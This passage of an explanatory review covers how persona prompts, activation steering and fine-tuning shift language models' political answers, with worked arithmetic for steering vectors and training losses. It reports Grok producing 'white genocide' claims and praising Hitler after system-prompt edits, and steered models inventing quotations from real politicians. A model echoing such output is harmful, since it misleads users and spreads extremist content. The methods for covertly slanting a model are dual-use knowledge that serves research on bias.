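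Batzner and colleagues also compared "You are Alice Weidel" with "I am Alice Weidel" and found little difference for any leader. For the Greens, agreement was higher with the "I am" version, at 73%. An operator's control over the system prompt may therefore matter less than it seems, since a user who states an identity in the chat can have a similar effect.

### When a stronger persona moves answers less

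Bućan and colleagues found that a persona's effect stops growing steadily with its intensity at the far left, so an operator can't reliably choose a position there by adjusting the wording. Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok moved less from their baselines under the most extreme left-wing persona than under the intermediate one. Kimi and Qwen also retreated on the economic axis, but their total displacement still grew because they kept moving on the society axis. The researchers call this pattern saturation.

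Neutral answers fell from 38% without a persona to 2% under the most extreme left-wing one, so a shift towards neutrality doesn't explain the reversals. One possible reason is that training limits how far a model will go. The questionnaire could also be responsible. A revolutionary who rejects private ownership might oppose higher taxes on companies because the companies would stay in private hands, and a questionnaire would usually score that answer as right-wing. The answers alone can't show which explanation is correct, and Bućan and colleagues don't treat the reversals as statistically proven for individual models.

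Stronger personas made the models behave more alike. The researchers recorded how much each model's answer to each of the 70 items changed, and correlated these changes between every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.34 to 0.46 for the mild personas and 0.66 to 0.81 for the most extreme. Under the most extreme authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three quarters of the items. Small changes are noisier than large ones, which would lower the correlation for mild personas even if the models responded in the same way. Still, a mild persona that an operator has tuned on one model may well change different answers on another.

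### Unusual combinations of views

Each of the 12 personas specified a position on one dimension, but the models moved on others too. Left-wing personas also made them more progressive, and authoritarian ones made them more traditional. Few results landed in the left-traditional and right-progressive corners of the plane, possibly because no persona had specified those combinations. Bućan and colleagues therefore wrote four more personas, one for each corner, and ran each of them five times. For the two sparse corners, they wrote a "Faithful Distributist", who was left-wing on economics and traditional on society, and an "Open-Market Modernist", who was right-wing on economics and progressive on society.

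The next table shows how close each model came to the corners. For comparison, the centre of the plane is 71 points from every corner. The last column gives the area of the four-sided figure formed by a model's average positions under the four new personas.

| Model | Mean displacement, original 12 personas | Distance from usual corners | Distance from unusual corners | Share of plane covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
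| Kimi K2 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 42.0 | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 | 25.4 | 36.1 | 32.5% |
| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 31.9 | 44.8 | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 | 41.8 | 52.2 | 11.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 | 43.7 | 49.5 | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 24.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 10.6% |

Every model came 6 to 13 points closer to the usual corners, left-progressive and right-traditional, than to the unusual ones. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek stayed fairly near their default positions whichever combination the prompt requested, although the simpler personas had moved them by 24 to 29 points on average. Grok covered the largest area despite a below-average displacement in the main study, so mean displacement is a poor guide to the range of views a model can express.

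A second set of four personas combined the economic and government axes and didn't mention society. The models' society scores still differed by 32 to 62 points between the personas that produced the most traditional and most progressive scores. All seven models scored as traditional under the authoritarian right-wing persona and as progressive under the other three.

The models may have learned that certain views belong together, but the questionnaire also links the axes. Some of its items count towards more than one axis, so even a model that followed its persona perfectly couldn't reach every corner. On the Political Compass, each proposition counts towards at most one axis, yet *Navigating the digital spectrum* found a similar gap there. Its authoritarian-left persona moved economic answers to the left, but social answers stayed at about chance.

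Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B could both give authoritarian answers to social questions, but they did so less often when the authoritarian persona was left-wing than when it was right-wing. For Gemma, 81% of social answers were on the authoritarian side under the authoritarian-right persona, compared with 53% under the authoritarian-left one. For Qwen, the shares were 75% and 46%. Refusals don't explain the difference, since a search for refusal phrases matched only 0.04% of the written explanations for social answers under the authoritarian-left persona.

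Some of those explanations suggest another reason. In its authoritarian-left role, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. It also rejected the principle of "an eye for an eye", arguing that offenders should be reformed and that crime has roots in society. Both answers count as libertarian. An authoritarian socialist could give the first answer, so the test may be scoring a sensible reading of the role as a failure. The second answer is harder to defend that way, because harsh punishment is compatible with authoritarian socialism.

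The second set of personas from Bućan and colleagues supports the idea that the scale is partly at fault. Their questionnaire scores state authority and social tradition separately. When asked to play a left-wing authoritarian, GPT-5, Grok, Kimi and Qwen reached the left-authoritarian quadrant but stayed progressive on social tradition. A single social axis would combine the two scores, which would partly cancel out. This is only a partial explanation, because the studies used different models and questionnaires. An operator who wants an unusual combination of views would do better to specify a position on each issue than to rely on a label, and should then check each answer.

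### What a persona changes inside the model

A persona prompt works through the model's activations. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) found that such a prompt does more than add a "conservative" component to the residual stream; it also changes the model's other concepts. The study used one-sentence system prompts, such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican," in eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters, and examined Llama 3.1 8B most closely.

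The researchers asked the model about 9,493 common words, with questions like "What does this word mean to you?", and recorded the activations at the end of each question. They also built 33 axes, such as good–bad and soft–hard, by averaging the differences between the activations for ten pairs of opposite words. They repeated this under each system prompt and could then test whether words closer to the "liberal" end of one axis were also closer to the "good" end of another.

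With no system prompt, where a word lay between liberal and conservative was unrelated to where it lay between bad and good (correlation 0.02). Under the liberal persona, words nearer the liberal end were also nearer "good" (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words nearer the conservative end were nearer "good" (0.79). The personas also shifted less obviously political concepts. "Hard" was more closely associated with "strong" and "good" under the conservative persona, and "collective" with "strong" and "successful" under the liberal one. These differences appeared about halfway through the models' layers. They were similar across the eight models and resembled the differences between simple word models trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails.

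The rearrangement of concepts under a persona has some effect on what the model does. Kozlowski and colleagues pushed the activations along one axis, such as soft–hard, while the model judged words on another, such as good–bad. They then compared the side effects on those judgments with the layout of concepts under each persona. Under the conservative persona, the side effects correlated at 0.74 with that persona's own layout and at 0.57 with the liberal one. Under the liberal persona, they correlated at 0.59 with its own layout and at 0.44 with the conservative one. Each persona's own layout was the better predictor, but the two layouts are similar in many respects.

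A persona also changed the readings of linear probes that the researchers had trained, without a persona, to separate true statements from false ones. The probes remained mostly accurate on uncontroversial facts. On contested topics such as election integrity or climate change, the conservative persona moved claims that liberals tend to endorse to the "untrue" side. This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a model represents false facts from a prompt differently from true statements. But their prompts described invented facts, while Americans already disagree about the claims tested here, and the model's training data includes plenty of text in which conservatives call such claims false. The probe may be detecting what a conservative would call true. Still, Llama rarely denied that climate change is real when it answered as a conservative.

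A party label may bring a whole set of associations with it, which could help explain why familiar combinations of views are easier to reach. Kozlowski and colleagues tested only the two standard American personas, so nobody has yet checked whether a left-wing traditionalist persona produces its own coherent layout or a blend of the two.

### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Persona experiments use long, deliberate descriptions of a worldview, but changing a few lines of a commercial product's system prompt can also matter. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok repeatedly raised false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt and then made the prompt public, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). By early July, the company had added an instruction to assume that viewpoints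 from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

The New York Times tested the effect of such changes by running Grok through its API with the system prompts xAI had used at different times. It asked 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises the results. By 11 July, the updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those on government and the economy. With a prompt from May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with a July prompt that told it to be "politically incorrect", it named the left. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and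 Gemini.

A brief general instruction shifted many of Grok's answers in the direction Elon Musk had publicly asked for, but not those on social topics such as abortion. According to The Decoder, these still leaned left, and heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* describes them as having moved further left.

Shortly before the 11 July version, an update late on 7 July led Grok to praise Adolf Hitler and call itself "MechaHitler". In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI explains that the update had mistakenly brought back a set of old instructions and was active for 16 hours. The company then looked for the cause through ablations, removing parts of the prompt to see whether the behaviour went away. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes on his blog, xAI blames three lines. One told Grok that it was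 "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two, which had no political content, told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering and to reply like a human in an engaging way.

Those two lines show why reading a prompt may not be enough to predict its effect. An instruction to match the tone of a post is harmless for most posts, but it encourages extremist replies to extremist posts. A questionnaire might not have revealed the problem, because its items have no hostile tone to copy. An operator would have to test a new prompt on the kinds of messages the product receives.

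Outsiders can check only part of this account. xAI keeps a public collection of Grok's prompts, but Willison noticed that the line about political correctness doesn't appear in the collection's history. *Don't Change My View* (2025) tests a way to detect such edits from a model's answers alone. The method worked on short artificial prompts and on one longer prompt, a version of Grok 4's published prompt that the researchers rewrote to favour a conservative Christian worldview.

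But detecting a change doesn't show what caused it. Timoneda asked two releases of Grok about abortion. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers, while Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who had presented themselves as strongly liberal. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended that difference or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

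## Activation steering along a political direction

Adding a political vector to a model's activations can move its text to the left or right with no political instruction in the prompt. Stronger steering usually makes the text more slanted on average, but individual answers vary a lot, and some move in the opposite direction. If the steering is too strong, the model stops writing coherent sentences. The political steering experiments described here used open models of at most 8 billion parameters, most of them released in 2023 or 2024.

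### Finding a direction

The simplest steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations on right-wing and left-wing texts:

$$v = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{x\in L} h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for text $x$ at one layer, and $R$ and $L$ are the right-wing and left-wing sets. Researchers often compute a vector for every layer and several token positions, then pick one, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes.

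This method treats every average difference between the two sets as political. If the right-wing texts are also shorter or more formal, the vector will include length and formality. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, sentence structure, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing among the differences that can contaminate a vector. Careful researchers therefore pair texts that differ only in their politics.

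The other common method takes the direction from a linear probe. The probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, so its list of weights is a direction. The two methods can give quite different directions. For example, if formality varies widely from text to text and right-wing texts are slightly more formal on average, the difference of averages includes that gap in full. A probe gives formality less weight because it is an unreliable guide to politics.

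*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) found a large gap between the probe and the difference of averages, using the same 190,491 congressional tweets as *The Neutral Mask*. At layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probe gave a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one 94.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the difference of averages and 50% for guessing. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. That may be right, but the gap alone doesn't show it, because the probe also uses a single direction and still separates the parties well.

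A direction that detects political leaning well in a model's activations may still steer the model poorly. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, steered with the difference of averages, partly because it had been more effective than probe weights in earlier work on truthfulness.

### A worked example

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activation at some layer is $h = (2, 1)$ and the political direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1 and points to the right. The political reading is the dot product of the two:

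$$h\cdot u = 2\times 0.6 + 1\times 0.8 = 2.0$$

The activation's length is $\sqrt{2^2+1^2} = 2.236$, so a push of 20% of that length adds $0.447$ times $u$:

$$h' = (2, 1) + 0.447\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.268,\ 1.358), \qquad h'\cdot u = 2.447$$

The push raises the political reading by exactly its own size, 0.447. Suppose formality has its own direction, $w$, and the cosine between $u$ and $w$ is 0.3. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, 0 that they are at right angles, and −1 that they are opposite. The push then unintentionally raises the formality reading too, by $0.447 \times 0.3 = 0.134$. Halving the push would halve both changes, so reducing the strength doesn't make steering more selective.

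A researcher who knows $w$ can partly fix this by steering with $u - 0.3w$ instead of $u$. The formality reading then stays the same, and the political reading still rises by 0.407. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction in Qwen3.5-9B to test whether two behaviours move together because their directions overlap. Subtraction can protect only traits whose directions are already known.

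A researcher can also remove the political component by subtracting all of it:

$$h - (h\cdot u)\,u = (2, 1) - 2.0\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8,\ -0.6)$$

Removal sets the political reading to zero. It also lowers formality by $2.0 \times 0.3 = 0.6$, more than four times as much as the push raised it. Removal can therefore be more disruptive than the push.

These figures are exact only at the layer where the researcher intervenes. Later layers transform the altered activation nonlinearly, so only an experiment can show how the intervention affects the text.

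### From lawmakers' votes to steered essays

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) ran the first detailed test of political steering in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B. For each of 552 American politicians, they asked the model for a statement by that person and started the reply with "In 2019, [name] said that". They recorded the activations at that point, before the model had written anything.

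They took these activations from attention heads. Each layer has many heads that work in parallel, and each head produces a small vector. Llama 2 7B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, 1,024 in all. Kim and colleagues trained a separate probe on each head to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists calculate this score from votes in Congress, and it runs from −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative.

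The best head's predictions for politicians left out of the training had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores in all three models. Non-linear probes did about as well, which supports the idea that a straight line through activation space captures the scale. Shuffling the scores at random among the politicians reduced the best correlation to about 0.15. The same probes ranked 400 news outlets by political slant with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, although their training had included no news outlets.

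To steer the model, Kim and colleagues changed the output of the most predictive heads at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $x$ is a head's activation, $\theta$ is its probe direction and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its activations, which scales the push to how much that head normally varies. The strength $\alpha$ is the same for all the chosen heads. Positive values of $\alpha$ push the model towards conservative text and negative values towards liberal text.

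The researchers then had the models write essays on nine issues while steering between 16 and 96 heads at seven strengths from −30 to 30. This produced 1,134 essays, one for each combination of model, issue, strength and number of heads. GPT-4o rated each essay on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. As a check, ten people with mixed political views rated 21 of the essays, and their average ratings closely matched GPT-4o's.

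In all three models, stronger steering made essays more conservative or more liberal on average, depending on its direction. With 64 or more steered heads, the correlation between strength and slant was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Squaring these figures suggests that strength explained a bit over a third of the variation in Llama 2's essays and about 15% in the others. Some of the remaining variation probably comes from pooling nine issues on which the models start from different positions. Even so, strength predicts the average slant of many essays much better than the slant of a single essay.

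Steering was most reliable on immigration and abortion and least reliable on free speech and trust in science, though the correlation was still positive there. Kim and colleagues suspect that the models have learned a wider range of positions on immigration and abortion. A vector for "conservative" can't move an answer far if conservatives and liberals say similar things about the issue.

How far steering shifts an essay also depends on where the model starts. All three models wrote somewhat liberal essays without steering. On same-sex marriage, the unsteered Llama 2 argued that everyone should be able to marry the person they love, and a liberal push of −20 changed little besides the wording. A conservative push of +20 produced an essay that first supported marriage regardless of gender and then defined marriage as between a man and a woman. A rating near the middle of the scale can therefore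 come from an essay that contradicts itself as well as from one with moderate views.

Steering also worked on events that couldn't have been in Llama 2's training data. Given a neutral summary of the 2023 American car workers' strike, the model generated text praising the workers' solidarity at a steering strength of −20 and text calling the strike unnecessary at +20. For this strike and a 2024 law on nuclear energy, the correlation between steering strength and slant was about 0.47. The vector can evidently change how the model interprets new facts.

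When the steering strength went beyond 30 in either direction, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of each model's texts coherent. At −50, Mistral's essay on abortion turned into a loop of the same few words. An operator therefore can't get a more extreme position by raising the strength past 30.

The effect of steering also depended heavily on the layer. In Llama 2, steering strength and the slant of the model's text correlated at 0.54 when the researchers changed attention heads in layers 1 to 21, but at −0.02 when they changed heads in layers 22 to 32. One of the model's ten most predictive heads is in layer 26, so the later layers do contain political information, but changing it there no longer affects what the model writes. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of where steering will work.

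Activation steering controls the size of the political shift reasonably well, at least on average, and can move a model in either direction. It can't target individual issues, because the same vector moves all nine. Its effect on other political axes is unknown, because the ratings used a single scale from liberal to conservative.

### How much the probe reads from names

The probes were trained on prompts that contained little more than a politician's name, so they may partly detect whom the model recognises. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested this by asking three models to spell politicians' names backwards, a task with no political content. Probes on the best heads still predicted the politicians' voting scores, with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the original prompt. Much of the probes' success therefore doesn't depend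 on a political task. The direction can still be useful for steering, since it changed essays that mentioned no politicians.

Nourji also trained probes on 695 members of the European Parliament who served between 1999 and 2004. The best heads reached correlations of only 0.42 for Llama 2, 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B, probably because the training data mentions European members less often. The age of the data isn't the main reason, since probes on members of Congress from the same years reached 0.80 to 0.87. The heads that best predicted European scores were largely the same ones that best predicted American scores, which suggests a partly shared representation. Nourji did no steering, so it is unknown whether a European vector would shift the models' text politically.

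Kim and colleagues found a similar limit when they applied their American probes to 411 parties around the world. The overall correlation was 0.53. It was above 0.84 in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but negative in some other countries. In those countries, pushing a model towards "conservative" in the American sense might well move it in the wrong direction on the local scale.

### The Amplifying Mirror

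Tam's experiment shows more clearly what can go wrong in individual answers. It intervened in the residual stream at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. By that layer the partisan direction is stable, and enough layers remain for a change to affect the text. Tam gave the model 150 openings of sentences on contested issues and pushed its activations left or right by 15–30% of their length, about the size of the push in the worked example. In a third condition, Tam removed the partisan component altogether. The table paraphrases five of the results:

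| Opening | Pushed left | Pushed right | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicare for All would" | give every American fairer coverage | be "a nightmare for taxpayers" | be a step back for patient care |
| "Raising the minimum wage to $15 would" | help about 41 million workers | cost the average family about $1,200 a year | help low earners but might cost jobs |
| "Repealing Obamacare would" | be reckless | raise costs for people who are already ill | cause a public health crisis |
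| "Packing the Supreme Court would be" | a "grave threat" to democracy | a power grab by Trump | a disaster for democracy |
| "Bernie Sanders represents" | the progressive wing, as a champion of workers | the radical left | Vermont in the Senate |

The first two rows show clear reversals of stance. On the minimum wage, the model even cited studies that matched each stance, one by the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute and the other by the libertarian Cato Institute.

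When steered to the right, the model still opposed repealing Obamacare and listed medical charities that opposed repeal too. Steering failed in both directions on adding judges to the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats. The model attacked the idea when steered to the left. When steered to the right, it called the idea a power grab by Trump, then argued that a larger court would be constitutional. Similar failures occur outside politics. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which the same steering vector helped on some inputs and weakened or reversed the behaviour on others.

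Tam describes the changes as systematic and predictable, but illustrates them with examples and gives no success rate for the 150 openings. The examples show that steering can reverse a stance and that it can fail, but not how often to expect either result.

Some of the steered text also contained invented quotations from real people. When steered to the right at the weakest strength, the model attributed to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks a claim that Medicare for All would raise taxes by 20–30%. When steered to the left, it quoted Barack Obama at an online fundraiser condemning the expansion of the Supreme Court. Other text steered to the left included statements attributed to Anthony Fauci and several other doctors. Tam could find no source for the quotations. They are easy to believe because the speakers were real and usually belonged to the political camp that the steering favoured.

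Steering clearly influenced whom the model quoted, but it is less certain that it caused the model to invent quotations. The published examples don't include unsteered completions, and small models often make up sources when they continue a sentence that sounds like the start of a news article. Removing the partisan direction also produced a false byline for the legal commentator Jonathan Turley. A fair test would count false quotations with and without steering.

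Steering affected some questions with no explicit political content. Asked for the best places to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its advice on cars and home energy showed no partisan change. An operator who used steering to change policy answers would therefore also change some everyday advice.

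A sparse autoencoder helps explain why the party direction covers so much. Of the ten features that contributed most to predicting a tweet's party at layer 18, five had recognisable political themes. One responded to Democratic tweets about voting rights, and another to Republican attacks on the administration over taxes, immigration, censorship and energy. The party direction combines such themes, so steering a single feature might be more selective, but Tam used the features only to interpret the direction.

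### Why removing the direction didn't produce neutral text

Without its partisan component, the model described Bernie Sanders plainly and gave a fairly balanced answer on the minimum wage. It still showed a slant on other issues, though not consistently towards one party. It argued against Medicare for All and a larger Supreme Court, but for keeping Obamacare.

Tam offers three possible explanations, which can all be true at once. First, political preferences may be spread throughout the model's weights, so no single direction contains them. Second, partisanship may occupy several dimensions, and the probe found only the strongest one. Third, later layers may rebuild the partisan signal from other information that earlier layers have already processed and attention can still reach, such as the words "Medicare for All" in the prompt.

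Another problem is that removal sets the political reading to zero, which may not be the midpoint between the parties. In the worked example, suppose that left-wing texts have an average reading of 1.0 and right-wing texts an average of 3.0. The activation's reading of 2.0 is then in the middle, and removing the component takes it to 0, further left than the average left-wing text. *The Neutral Mask* found a large constant in its partisan scores, which shows that such an offset can be substantial. Setting each activation's reading to the midpoint instead would fix this problem but not the other three.

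A model also needs information about what each side thinks to present both sides of an argument, so there is no reason to expect a balanced answer from a model that lacks it. Removing what distinguishes the two sides could make the text vaguer, or leave whichever argument is more common in the training data.

### Steering towards balance

In *Steering Towards Fairness*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) tried to cancel a model's political lean by adding a vector rather than removing a direction. They built pairs of opposing prompts from the Political Compass and trained separate probes for the economic and social axes in Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. They tested individual vectors, each taken from one layer and added back to the same layer, and an ensemble vector, which was a weighted average of the vectors from five layers and was added to all five.

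Their main measure of bias counted words. The progressive list for the social axis included "equality" and "rights", and the conservative list included "traditional" and "heritage". The score for a reply was

$$\text{bias} = \frac{n_{+}-n_{-}}{n_{+}+n_{-}}$$

where $n_{+}$ and $n_{-}$ are the numbers of words from the two lists. Nadeem and colleagues then measured how far steering reduced the size of the score, ignoring its sign. In English, the ensemble vector cut social bias by about 50% but economic bias by less than 5%. The individual vector did the reverse, with a cut of up to 30% on economics and less than 5% on social questions.

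These figures are weak evidence of balance, because a word count doesn't show which side a reply takes. The economic lists include "regulation" on the left and "growth" on the right, so the sentence "Regulation kills growth" would score zero, as would a balanced reply or a vague one with no listed words. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that their lists may miss subtler bias. They also used an automatic classifier of agreement and disagreement, and in Urdu both models' scores ended up closer to zero.

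Steering strength is also hard to choose. The best results came at a strength of 1.0, and stronger steering worked less well. A fixed steering adjustment balances an answer only if it opposes the answer's lean and is about the right size, and it would make a neutral answer lean. Since a model leans by different amounts on different issues, one strength can't suit them all. The researchers also noticed some entanglement between the social and economic axes, even though they had trained a separate vector for each.

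### One vector in five languages

Gurgurov and colleagues measured the default positions of seven models in 14 languages, but they tested steering only on Llama 3.1 8B, in five languages. They derived a vector for each attention head from English liberal and conservative texts and steered a quarter of the model's heads. In English, this moved the model's Political Compass position in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the prompt. The English vectors also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

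In some of those languages, however, the model stopped giving usable answers. The table shows the average number of unusable answers to the test's 62 propositions:

| Language | No steering | Conservative, strength 25 | Liberal, strength 25 | Conservative, strength 30 | Liberal, strength 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
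| French | 8.2 | 17.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 |
| Turkish | 0.6 | 0.1 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| Romanian | 2.9 | 25.6 | 4.5 | 37.1 | 34.5 |

At strength 30, the conservative push in Romanian left only about 25 usable answers. With so many answers missing, a change in the overall score reflects both which propositions the model still answered and how it answered them. The losses follow no consistent political pattern. At strength 25, the liberal push did the most damage in Turkish and the conservative push did the most in Romanian. A strength that is safe in English may therefore be far too high in another language. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) tries to solve this by aligning the vectors of different languages and adapting the strength. It reports more stable reductions in bias than with Nadeem's type of ensemble.

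The English result is good evidence that steering can shift questionnaire answers in both directions, and that the effect doesn't depend on one wording. But a single liberal–conservative vector can't set the test's economic and social scores independently, so an operator who wanted a left-wing authoritarian model would need at least two vectors.

### Separating economics from authority

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, tried to find such separate vectors for the economic, diplomatic, civil and social dimensions of politics. They had GPT-4o write left- and right-leaning statements for each dimension, based on 970 news headlines. They looked for the vectors in eight open models using differences between average activations, probe weights and a method that finds the main direction in which the paired statements differ.

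Some directions overlapped unexpectedly in the early layers. At layer 8 of Llama 3 8B, the vector for economic equality had a cosine of 0.85 with the vector for state authority. In the worked example, a push of 0.447 towards equality would raise the authority reading by 0.38. At layer 28 the cosine was −0.17, and the same push would lower the authority reading by 0.08. Both cosines come from the third method, which was the least accurate at classifying statements, so the early overlap may partly reflect a poor vector.

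If the pattern holds, it is hard to steer a model both selectively and effectively. The axes are easier to separate in late layers, but Hu and colleagues found that interventions at very early or very late layers either distorted the activations or barely changed them. Kim and colleagues also got almost no effect from steering the last third of Llama 2's layers. Hu and colleagues ran their main steering tests on layers 15 to 25, where the axes may not be fully separated.

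A few examples illustrate the effect on text. Asked whether inheritance is a legitimate form of wealth, Mistral 7B focused on inequality when steered towards equality and defended inheritance when steered towards the market. The defence still mentioned some concerns at a strength of 1.5, and the text became less coherent at 2.5. This suggests that the range of usable strengths is narrow.

The experiment didn't measure whether steering with one vector also shifted the text on the other three dimensions. Separate vectors are necessary for independent control but don't guarantee it, because later layers can mix the dimensions again. Testing this would only require steering with each vector in turn and scoring the replies on all four dimensions.

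### From essays to votes and judgments of bias

A vector that changes a model's essays may have a different effect on another task. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied Kim and colleagues' method to Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In one task, the steered models judged whether 240 short political statements leaned liberal or conservative.

When Zhang pushed Llama 2 to the left, it labelled more of the statements conservative, and when he pushed it to the right, it labelled more of them liberal. The model seems to have judged the statements from its own shifted position, as a committed partisan might see moderates as opponents. The table shows the correlation between strength and the average label, where a negative number means that a push to the left produced more "conservative" labels:

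| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These correlations look much stronger than those for the essays, but they relate steering strength to averages over many statements, which hide the variation between individual answers. They also measure how regular the change was, not how large it was.

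Llama 3.1 usually moved the other way and called more statements liberal after a push to the left. Zhang suggests that its later training merged its representation of ideology with its perception of bias. A simpler possibility is that the vector made the model more likely to write the word "liberal". Neither account explains why the effect reversed when Zhang steered 32 heads. An operator couldn't predict even the direction of this side effect without testing the exact model and settings.

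Votes were harder to change with steering. Zhang asked the models whom they would vote for "as a liberal" or "as a conservative", with Joe Biden and Donald Trump as the options. The liberal persona chose Biden at every steering strength in all three models. For the conservative persona, steering to the right made Llama 3.1 and Qwen slightly more likely to choose Trump, but made Llama 2 more likely to choose Biden.

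One explanation is that a model's choice of candidate depends on representations other than the ideological direction, such as what it has learned about each candidate. Another is that "as a liberal" in the prompt nearly gives the answer, leaving little for the vector to change. Asking the same question without a persona would help separate the two. As it stands, the experiment shows that steering at these strengths often couldn't override an explicit instruction about political identity.

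In a third task, Zhang asked the models to rewrite political statements in neutral language, and here the vector did override the instruction. Under strong steering to the left, a rewritten statement about transgender people's access to bathrooms referred to "systemic oppression and discrimination". Under equally strong steering to the right, the rewrite emphasised individuals and then became incoherent. A developer who steers a chatbot to write more conservative essays may therefore also change how it edits a user's text or judges whether a news story is biased, and would not discover this by testing only the essays.

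## Fine-tuning a model towards a chosen position

Fine-tuning can move a model to the left or right of its starting point even when the prompt doesn't name an ideology. Moving it to an exact position is harder. When researchers trained small models for five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, political questionnaires could separate left, centre and right, but could not separate the two positions on the left from each other, or the two on the right.

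### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of answers that the developer has chosen. For a question $x$ and a chosen answer made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gives to each token after the question and the tokens before it. Suppose the chosen answer to "Should the minimum wage be raised?" has three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 2.52. Doubling the first probability lowers the loss by 0.69, while raising the last one to certainty lowers it by only 0.22. Training therefore has most to gain from the tokens the model finds unlikely, such as an opening "No" from a model that usually answers "Yes".

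Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs two answers to each question, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between them:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $p_0$ is the model before DPO. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how soon the loss levels off. A larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to the original.

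Suppose a developer wants an economically right-wing model. The preferred answer is "No, employers and workers should settle wages" and the rejected one is "Yes, the state should raise it". The original model gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.60. Real answers are longer and far less probable, but only the ratios matter. The table compares two possible results of training, with $\beta = 0.1$:

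| | "No" answer | "Yes" answer | Any other answer | SFT loss on "No" | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.693 |
| Result A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.616 |
| Result B | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 2.30 | 0.616 |

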